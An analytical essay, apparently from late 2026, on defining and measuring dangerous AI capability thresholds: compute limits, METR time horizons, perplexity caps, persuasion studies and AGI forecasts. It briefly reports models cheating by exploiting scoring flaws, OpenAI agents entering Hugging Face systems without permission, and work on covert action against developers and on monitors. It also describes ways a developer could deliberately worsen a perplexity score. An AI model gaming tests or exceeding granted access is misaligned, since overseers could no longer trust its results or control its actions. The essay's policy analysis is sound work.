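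It has also become less clear who at OpenAI does the assessing. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that in both accounts, separate people are responsible for areas such as biology and cyber. OpenAI added that they all report to its head of safety, who would presumably have to resolve any differences in how they read words like "novice" or "hardened".

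In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", citing about 80 incidents, and the company announced agreements with four independent evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments. For example, METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers. The evaluators will see far more than outsiders usually do. But none of the assignments it describes includes deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so an evaluator could criticise OpenAI's decision but couldn't overturn it.

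A court could, in principle, hold a developer to the wording of its thresholds. If California sought a fine under SB 53 because OpenAI had broken its own framework, a judge might have to decide what "in conjunction with" or "halt" means. OpenAI has complicated this by covering its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework. It calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but says that framework includes internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The company could argue that its commitment to halt at Critical is one of these practices, and so no court can enforce it.

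The document written for lawmakers also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. OpenAI says the document covers internal models only in some cases, for risks from a model getting around human oversight. Astra was still unreleased in August, when the question of a halt came up, so the document might have barely applied to it.

On 30 November OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide thresholds. Each company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models were about to pass an agreed level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how the thresholds would be enforced and what role governments might play. Shared wording would at least stop one company from quietly changing its own. But if each developer still decided when its model had reached a threshold, OpenAI could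 announce that it couldn't rule out having reached one, while a rival with similar test results ruled it out.

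## Can a measured number stand in for the danger?

Two companies with similar test results would have less room to disagree if they had agreed on a number and a cut-off beforehand. But the number would only be a proxy for danger, so anyone relying on it would need to know how many dangerous models the cut-off would classify as safe, and how many harmless ones as dangerous.

### Where to draw the line

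In a hypothetical example, 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of the dangerous models and clears 90% of the harmless ones. The test flags 80 dangerous models and 90 harmless ones, so only 47% of the flagged models are dangerous. It also clears 20 dangerous models.

A regulator who finds those 20 models alarming could lower the score at which the test flags a model. The lower cutoff might catch 95% of the dangerous models but clear only 70% of the harmless ones.

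| | First line | Stricter line |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged, out of 100 | 80 | 95 |
| Harmless models flagged, out of 900 | 90 | 270 |
| Share of flagged models that are dangerous | 47% | 26% |
| Share of cleared models that are dangerous | 2.4% | 0.8% |

The stricter cut-off catches 15 more dangerous models but also flags 180 more harmless ones, or 12 false alarms for each extra dangerous model caught. It is better only if missing a dangerous model does more than 12 times as much harm as a false alarm. A needless halt in development does far more harm than needless safeguards, so the same test may need one cut-off for halting development and another for requiring safeguards. The regulator can't set either without deciding how much each kind of mistake matters.

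The percentages also depend on how common dangerous models are. If half of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the first line would clear 550 models, and 100 of those, or 18%, would be dangerous. The test would be as good as before, but a pass would be much less reassuring. If models keep getting more capable, developers should expect passes on their own tests to become less reassuring too.

Real regulators don't know any of these percentages. To learn how many dangerous models a test misses, they would need an independent way to tell which models are dangerous, and if they had a good one, they would have little need for the test.

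### Counting operations

Training compute has the most advantages as a proxy. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, point out that nobody can train a model without it, that developers can estimate it before training, and that others can verify it afterwards. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies, which can't afford to reach it. But Pistillo and colleagues accept that compute doesn't track every risk and would use it to trigger further scrutiny, which is roughly its role in the EU's presumption.

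Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) is more sceptical. Cohere is an AI developer that such rules might have covered, so it had an interest in the answer, but its comparison with medicine is useful. Doctors use a threshold for low birth weight because good evidence links weight to harm. A regulator who sets a compute threshold for AI has to assume that more compute means more ability, and that more ability means more risk. But developers can also increase a model's ability without more compute, by cleaning its training data or giving it tools. How much risk that ability creates depends partly on who uses the model and with what protections.

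One of Cohere's examples is that Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), performs worse than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. Size isn't the same as training compute, though. The usual approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text,

where a token is a word or part of a word. Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta used about 15 trillion for the Llama model, which gives 7 × 10^23. So the better model was 22 times smaller but used only about five times less compute. Cohere's point survives, but in a weaker form.

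Meta also released its model seven months after Falcon, so part of the gap comes from better methods. That supports Arnold and Bernardo's advice to keep updating compute thresholds. It is a weaker reason to stop counting compute, which is still a reasonable way to compare models built at the same time with similar methods.

### Chips built to fit under a limit

People can also change what they build to stay below a numerical limit. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The data rate mattered because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips. Within about a month, the American chip designer Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which was essentially its restricted A100 chip with the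 data rate cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia did the same with its next chip to make the H800, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. American officials dropped the data-rate test in October 2023 and added a limit on processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose processing score was just under 2,400, where one of the new limits began. It had about a seventh of the processing power of Nvidia's H100, so it was much worse for training. But its fast memory made it good at running finished models, and that use became more important as developers built models that reason at length before they answer.

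Nvidia complied with the law as written. Katalina, who compared AI developers to companies that plan around tax rules, would expect this. The limits still had an effect, since the chips Nvidia could legally sell were worse than the ones it couldn't, but the government had to keep rewriting the limits. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off to keep it capable of AI work, she would restrict it the next day. The numerical limits hadn't been enough, so she was in effect adding a vague standard that companies mustn't defeat the purpose of the rule.

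A developer could aim just below a compute threshold in the same way, by training a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a country where the law applies from 10^26 FLOP.

### Three scores for the same model

A test of what a model can do should measure the danger more directly than its training compute does. METR gives models and skilled people the same tasks and times the people. It then fits a curve to each model's results to find the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's "time horizon", and it would make an attractive threshold because the unit is easy to understand.

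In June 2026 METR's time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR got the lowest figure by counting cheating as failure and the highest by giving the model credit for it.

If a law had set a threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours, a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been well below it under the strictest scoring and far above it under the other two. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, a 24-fold difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

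The figures are so far apart partly because METR has few very long tasks. It regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current set of tasks, so the upper two values depend heavily on extending the curve beyond the data, and reclassifying a modest number of runs can change them substantially. More long tasks would help make these estimates more stable.

How to score cheating depends on what the threshold is for. A manager who wants to know how much engineering a model can finish should count a cheat as a failure, since the work isn't done. Someone who fears that a model will break out of a test environment should care about its skill at finding loopholes, and may not want to score that skill as zero. A legislature could get consistent results by fixing the scoring rule in advance, but it would then have to define cheating, and an unexpected shortcut might be either cheating or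 good work.

### How much help is significant?

For biological weapons, the closest thing to a direct measurement is a trial in which novices do real laboratory work. A large trial published in 2026 randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with ordinary internet resources only, on harmless tasks similar to the steps needed to build a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group.

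Taken at face value, AI made the novices slightly worse. But 4 of 77 novices succeeded with AI and 5 of 76 without it, so one more success in the AI group would have nearly closed the gap. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points either way, so the result is compatible both with AI making no difference and with AI nearly doubling the success rate.

This is a problem for a threshold such as "doubles the share of novices who complete the task", which seems precise enough to replace "significantly help". Researchers would need roughly 640 people, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. If a trial of that size found that the rate had risen by 90%, a company could truthfully report that its model was below the threshold.

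The novices with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, though the difference narrowly missed the usual test of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Statisticians call a result "significant" when chance is unlikely to explain it, but in Anthropic's threshold the word seems to mean help that is large enough to matter. A small effect can therefore be statistically significant, and a small trial can fail to show significance even when the effect is large enough to be frightening.

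Choosing which measure should count also takes judgement. Finishing the whole sequence is closest to the threat, but so few novices managed it that we can learn little from the comparison. The individual tasks give better statistics, but about something less dangerous. The participants also used models from mid-2025, so the results were already out of date when they were published. I would still rather have this trial than another multiple-choice test, but we can't use it to decide whether a new model has crossed the threshold.

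### How OpenAI computes log-perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" rather than on measurements of particular dangers. Developers would commit not to go past a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers usually calculate it for a base model, which has gone through pretraining on a huge body of text but not through the later training that turns it into a product. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The developer looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really came next, and repeats this for all *N* tokens:

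log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

If a model gives the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is 0.77. A model that gave every token a probability of 100% would score 0.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes OpenAI's test text as a fixed snapshot of its own code, which the company keeps out of training. The typical probability in the table below is the constant probability that would produce the same score, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

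| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown, but he expects "further transformative capabilities" |

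Pachocki argues that surprising abilities mainly emerge as models get better at prediction, and that ordinary tests become useless once models pass them. He also expects AI to take over more of the research on pretraining, which he thinks could produce many rapid advances as soon as 2027. Perplexity would reflect those advances whether people or AI made them, so using it would avoid the trouble Anthropic had in wording its threshold for automated research.

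The measure also works better than compute as algorithms become more efficient, because equally good models get the same score regardless of how many operations their training took. According to thezvi, Tenobrus, who works at METR but was commenting in a personal capacity, prefers it to compute for this reason.

Developers may also be able to predict a model's perplexity before a large training run. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's final score on the company's internal code from training runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. A company could therefore have a fair idea beforehand whether a model would cross a perplexity limit, but it usually can't predict whether a model would cross a threshold about weapons.

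### What the score leaves out

Pachocki lists four problems himself. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It misses improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step, which greatly increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because any text is partly unpredictable.

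The significance of an improvement in the score depends on the floor, which is unknown. Moving from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining error if the lowest possible score were 0.6, but only about a sixth if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in ability, so a developer can't tell from the score alone how large the next increase in ability will be.

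The second problem is that a perplexity limit isn't based on a threat model. Pachocki says it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which scores, and he doesn't know what will appear at 0.68. That could be a strength, since the limit would apply even to a danger that nobody had thought to list. But it is also a strange basis for a safety rule, because a company at the limit would have to stop without anyone being able to tell it what its next model might do.

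Perplexity has a mixed record. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomes OpenAI's chart, which runs to GPT-6.2 Astra and an internal model, as evidence that pretraining is still improving. But thezvi notes that the chart shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. During those years, models learned to reason at length and use tools, and in July 2025 OpenAI began treating a model as High in biology. A limit based on perplexity alone would probably have missed that model.

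The score began to improve again with GPT-5.3, the generation in which OpenAI first applied its High cyber safeguards. That fits Pachocki's argument better, but almost everything about AI models was improving at the time, so the improvement and the safeguards could have coincided without one causing the other. The evidence is also only a handful of data points from one company, and thezvi reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the chart's shape may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured the score.

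Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, examined the problem of later training using 19 reasoning models whose base models anyone can download. He fitted a straight-line formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and its base model's perplexity. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

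If this holds for the most advanced closed models, a limit that suited 2026 would let through models almost 14 points more capable by 2028, about a year of progress at the open frontier. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, and he isn't sure the result carries over. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve their base models would presumably work harder on later training. Ivanov does answer one of Ord's criticisms, that code is a misleading test because recent models train on more of it. He got much the same result with code, web text and a mixture of other material.

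### Ways to get a worse score

Per-token scores also depend on how a company's software splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look closer to any fixed limit. If two models predict a passage equally well, the negative logarithms might add up to 80 for each. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens would then score 0.80, while one that splits it into 125 would score 0.64 and appear to have crossed Pachocki's next window.

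OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust and that they hadn't made a specific proposal yet. They seem right about the adjustment, since dividing by the number of bytes of text, which doesn't depend on the tokens, would give both models the same score. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing by bytes when he published a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base. That score is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft has the same tokeniser and OpenAI gave it access to the test text. Suleyman called the access a special case, and other rivals probably can't expect to see OpenAI's private code.

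Deliberate cheating is harder to fix. Unlike most benchmarks, a cap would tempt companies to make their models look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but the first Z in the test text would give it infinite perplexity, because it assigns Z a probability of zero and perplexity rises without limit as that probability approaches zero.

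A subtler company could aim for a finite penalty. If one token in a thousand contained a Z and the model gave each such token a probability of 1 in 10^50, this would add about 0.115 to the average. A model that should have scored 0.65 would then score about 0.77 and appear well short of the limit.

An auditor would catch that trick quickly. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to recover abilities its developer had hidden. But they think some cases would be unclear even to an honest auditor. If a company trained its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps, the model's score on ordinary prediction might suffer as a side effect, and someone would have to decide whether the company was doing research or evading the rule.

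They also worry that, even if a cap works, developers would go on discovering better algorithms without using them. If somebody stole those discoveries or the industry relaxed the limit, progress could catch up very fast. They also think existing base models may be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. Even so, they favour the proposal, because a standard that gains some time is better than none and the industry could improve it later. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, would rather limit the compute companies can use. Davidmanheim agrees with him that a limit on pretraining alone is insufficient, but thinks perplexity is harder to game than most of the alternatives.

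I find the case for publishing these scores much stronger than the case for stopping at a particular score. Outsiders can learn from a company's trend even if they can't compare it with a rival's, and publishing the scores doesn't require agreement on what happens at 0.70.

Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also left open the condition for going past a limit. As an example of such a condition, he gave a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify how such a milestone would be measured or who would verify it.

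OpenAI's statement of principles for superintelligence claims less for the number. It calls perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes using it alongside other evaluations. Going beyond the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the models. The company accepts that interpreting such standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", and Larsen and colleagues want a reasonable third party to make that judgment.

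## Do definitions change what assessors look for and planners prepare for?

Definitions affect which abilities developers test. Developers test mainly for the dangers listed in their safety frameworks, so they may pay little attention to a danger that isn't listed. Definitions can also shape what governments prepare for. The 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iran narrowed the president's options because of how it defined a weapons programme, and Britain's demanding definition of autonomy let ministers say they had no plans for autonomous weapons.

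### The danger OpenAI stopped tracking

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, covered persuasion, hacking, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. In August 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk overall because of its persuasion score. The model was rated low in the other three categories. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework.

Under the new version, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021) and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit, citing its definition of severe harm, but it didn't address each criterion. It also argued that many of the problems needed a society-wide response. It kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and continued to investigate influence operations.

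Much better evidence about AI persuasion appeared in June 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several companies' models with human persuaders. Some of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with a person or model trying to persuade them. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political instead. The four experiments, including a later test with real money, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

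The researchers tried to help the humans perform well. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many returned for a second experiment after eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
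|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did.

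In the test with real money, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6p compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3p.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The participants had also volunteered for paid surveys, and few voters will spend 14 minutes reading a stranger's arguments without being paid.

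Persuasion is clearly measurable, then. The fading of its effects supports OpenAI on the last criterion, because a change of opinion that mostly disappears within a year is hardly irreversible. But a political campaign only has to change minds until polling day, and the election result stands even if opinions later drift back. OpenAI's severity criterion would probably exclude even a swung election, since it covers only mass casualties or enormous economic damage.

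The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reasoning for dropping the persuasion category unconvincing. He quoted the old Critical threshold, which covered content strong enough to make "almost anyone" act on a belief against their own interests. The AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested fell far short of that. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. So there is no sign that OpenAI let a Critical model through by dropping the category, but outsiders lost the regular grade they could have used to see whether models were getting closer to the threshold.

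### Dangers without an owner

Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* treats persuasion as one of several dangers for which companies have left no one responsible. The paper, which its author rewrote from a draft by an AI model, compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. It argues that whether a danger stays in a company's framework depends on whether the company can measure it, how severe it is, whether an auditor can check it, and how much addressing it would disadvantage the company against its competitors.

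In May 2026, OpenAI brought persuasion back under the narrower name "harmful manipulation" in its Frontier Governance Framework, a document for lawmakers, though it describes its work on the subject as exploratory. Regulators had begun to influence the list of risks by then, and Future of Being Human finds little evidence that the danger itself had suddenly grown.

In this case a company's own criteria narrowed the list of what assessors look for and the law widened it again, although people who prefer analytical definitions often warn that a legal list will narrow it. Who writes the list seems to matter more than how formal it is. A company can also widen its list voluntarily, as Google DeepMind did in September 2025 when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework.

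Other people kept studying persuasion after OpenAI's decision, and a government institute helped run the largest comparison of AI with human experts while the category was missing from OpenAI's documents. But none of OpenAI's capability thresholds depended on the results, so its framework didn't require new safeguards regardless of the findings.

### Why a company might want a short list

OpenAI defended the 2025 changes as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". There is a good practical argument for this. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 60 person-weeks to test each new model and needs 15 to assess one danger usefully. It can assess three dangers properly and have time left over. If it divides the same time among ten dangers, each gets six person-weeks, and all ten assessments may be unreliable.

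Adding persuasion to the capabilities that assessors test would take a lot of time. Hackenburg and colleagues needed a three-week tournament just to find good amateur persuaders, then waited months to learn how long the effects lasted. A company that releases several models a year can't repeat all this work for each one.

OpenAI could still run a smaller version. Its 2025 framework has a second list, called Research Categories, for dangers that don't meet the five criteria but deserve further work. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons there, partly because nobody can fully study them without classified information. Persuasion isn't on either list. Zvi got the suggestion to add it to the second from OpenAI's o3 model.

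One form of persuasion stayed on the second list. OpenAI's description of long-range autonomy includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed", such as tricking an employee into revealing a password. An assessor following the framework would have a reason to test whether a model can manipulate someone during a cyberattack, but not whether it can manipulate voters.

### A break in the mathematics

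A danger can also belong to a listed category without fitting the category's wording. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude model had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind lattice-based cryptography. Two of the main standards meant to protect data from future quantum computers depend on this mathematics. The result isn't a practical attack, because running the method would take far more computing resources than is realistic, according to cryptographers in Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

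Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive American government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those newer standards. Several AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in encryption in use today. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, an American official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, but wouldn't say which companies were involved.

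Official descriptions of the danger varied. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA called it a "significant threat", while a joint statement from the NSA and two other agencies said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true if the danger is serious but some years away. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, sounded more alarmed. Asked which systems were affected, he answered, "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography," according to Hindustan Times' *A quiet warning behind Big AI’s sudden rush to upgrade internet encryption*. Those two methods protect most web traffic.

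Nobody outside can check the secret discovery against a capability threshold, but a hypothetical one will do. Suppose a model finds a fast way to break RSA and writes it up as a proof. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity fits this badly:

- The exploit condition requires "functional zero-day exploits" in many critical systems. A weakness in RSA would affect every program that uses it, which is certainly many. But those programs would be working exactly as their makers intended, so an assessor could deny that they contained a flaw to exploit. And a proof isn't functional until somebody turns it into a working attack.
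- The strategy condition requires a model to "devise and execute" novel cyberattacks. A model that only produces a proof hasn't executed anything.

Even a working attack on encryption might not settle whether a threshold has been crossed. Intelligence agencies are already copying encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". Decrypting stored copies doesn't require breaking into anything, so an agency may do great harm without attacking a hardened system.

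The lower threshold, High, is vaguer than the higher one but works better for this case. It covers a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and easy decryption might well do that. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that because this threshold requires "automating", it could miss a model that makes human hackers far more effective before replacing them. However, the threshold's text introduces its examples of automation with the word "including", which suggests that other ways of removing a bottleneck also count.

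The published evidence suggests that assessors have looked for what the Critical wording describes. OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Cyber model Critical in November, and the results in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* all concern software flaws. They include 81 serious vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in Linux. A company might never run such tests on a model built for mathematics. Its safeguards against hacking requests might also let through a question about number theory.

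People noticed the cryptographic discoveries anyway, and the companies reported them. This is good evidence for trusting expert judgement, since specialists apparently understood the importance of something that the best-known threshold barely describes. But outsiders can't tell how long the companies waited, or whether another developer found the same thing and kept quiet. A reporting duty could address this if lawmakers worded it broadly, for example by covering any method that defeats a protection many critical systems share. The Chemical Weapons Convention's purpose test similarly covered a nerve agent that wasn't on any list.

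Zvi takes the episode as a warning that AI will gain abilities nobody was considering, and thinks that anyone who claims AI will only do the things on some list is "reasoning from a bad premise". That is a good reason to keep adding to a list and to assign someone to look for dangers outside it, but it doesn't show that the dangers already listed were the wrong ones.

### Three dates for general AI

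Planners have a similar difficulty with AGI, because the date they should prepare for depends partly on how they define it. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, has separate questions for a weak and a stronger version of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a third version in spring 2026.

| Forecasters | What the AI must do | Median date |
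|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | Pass a Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old Atari game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Pass a harder, two-hour Turing test, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a complicated model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

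A government would think it had two years or more than twenty, depending on whether it read only the first row or only the last.

The last date, 2050, is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and the chance reaches 50% only some years later. This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different experts.

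The whole gap cannot be attributed to definitions, because the forecasters also differ. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to answer these. When the Institute asked two groups about its own definition, one gave 2050 and the other, superforecasters with strong records of prediction, gave 2047. On Metaculus, forecasts for the two definitions are about four years apart. Neither difference accounts for the 18 years between 2032 and 2050. Someone would have to ask the same people about both definitions to find out how much of that gap comes from the wording.

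The definitions can't be ranked simply from easy to hard. The experts' version sounds like the strictest, but it leaves out physical work, while the stronger Metaculus version requires robotics. An AI system could outperform nearly every lawyer, programmer and biologist and still not meet the Metaculus definition because it couldn't assemble a model car. Somebody planning for cyberattacks has no reason to wait until a system meets the robotics requirement.

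The Metaculus questions resemble legal-style definitions because they fix the tests in advance, but they also show that fixed tests can become obsolete. The weak version allows fewer than ten copies of the American SAT exam in the model's training data. This was a sensible precaution against memorisation at the time, but developers now train models on much of the web, which contains far more than ten copies. Read strictly, the condition could exclude a model for reasons unrelated to its ability. The Institute instead asks when most of its panel will agree that AGI exists. This avoids obsolete tests, but makes the answer depend on the opinions of whoever is on the panel.

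### Planning without a finish line

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in a 2025 essay that AGI isn't a useful milestone under any of these definitions. They contrast it with the first nuclear explosion, which was unmistakable and had immediate military consequences. They argue that a company's announcement of AGI would have little direct effect, because businesses would still have to build products around the model, reorganise work and satisfy regulators, which could take decades. People might recognise the turning point only in retrospect, if there was one. They also separate capability from power, since the harm a model can do depends on what people let it control.

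This is convincing about economic growth. A hospital can't replace its radiologists on the day a better model comes out, and a labour ministry would learn more from watching employers than from a company's announcement. It is less convincing about dangers that need very little diffusion. A single intelligence agency with one copy of a code-breaking model could read stolen messages while the rest of the economy carried on as before. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they reached systems nobody had given them permission to enter.

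But those exceptions don't make AGI a better milestone, because none of these dangers requires a model that is good at everything. The exceptions support planning around triggers, which are specific, observable abilities that prompt a prepared response. A trigger has to come early enough to leave time to prepare that response. If preparation takes a year and the relevant ability doubles every four months, the ability will double three times in that year, so planners should start when the ability is at one-eighth of the dangerous level. For a danger that begins when models can complete 40-hour tasks, that means starting when models can complete five-hour tasks.

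Cryptographers already plan in roughly this way. If data must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption will take *y* years, and somebody will break the old encryption in *z* years, the owner is already too late to protect everything when

*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for ten years and needs four years to replace its systems, a total of 14 years. If its current encryption will be broken in 12 years, records it sends in the last two years before the replacement is finished could become readable before their ten years are up. The hospital doesn't need to know whether a quantum computer or an AI model will break the encryption, or whether the model counts as AGI.

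The American government seems to be following this logic. According to Free Press Journal, a 2026 executive order moved the deadline for federal agencies to finish replacing their encryption from 2035 to 2030, and new purchases for national security systems must meet the newer standards from January 2027. The government could set these dates without agreement that the danger had arrived. The estimate of *z* is still a guess, and one unexpected discovery could make it much shorter.

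Congress took a similar approach to AGI in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI by April 2026. The committee has to examine which technologies could lead to AGI over several time horizons and what America's rivals are doing, and the Pentagon must report to Congress early in 2027. A dispute over the meaning of AGI could change what the committee studies, but it wouldn't give the Pentagon a reason to put off the work until AGI existed.
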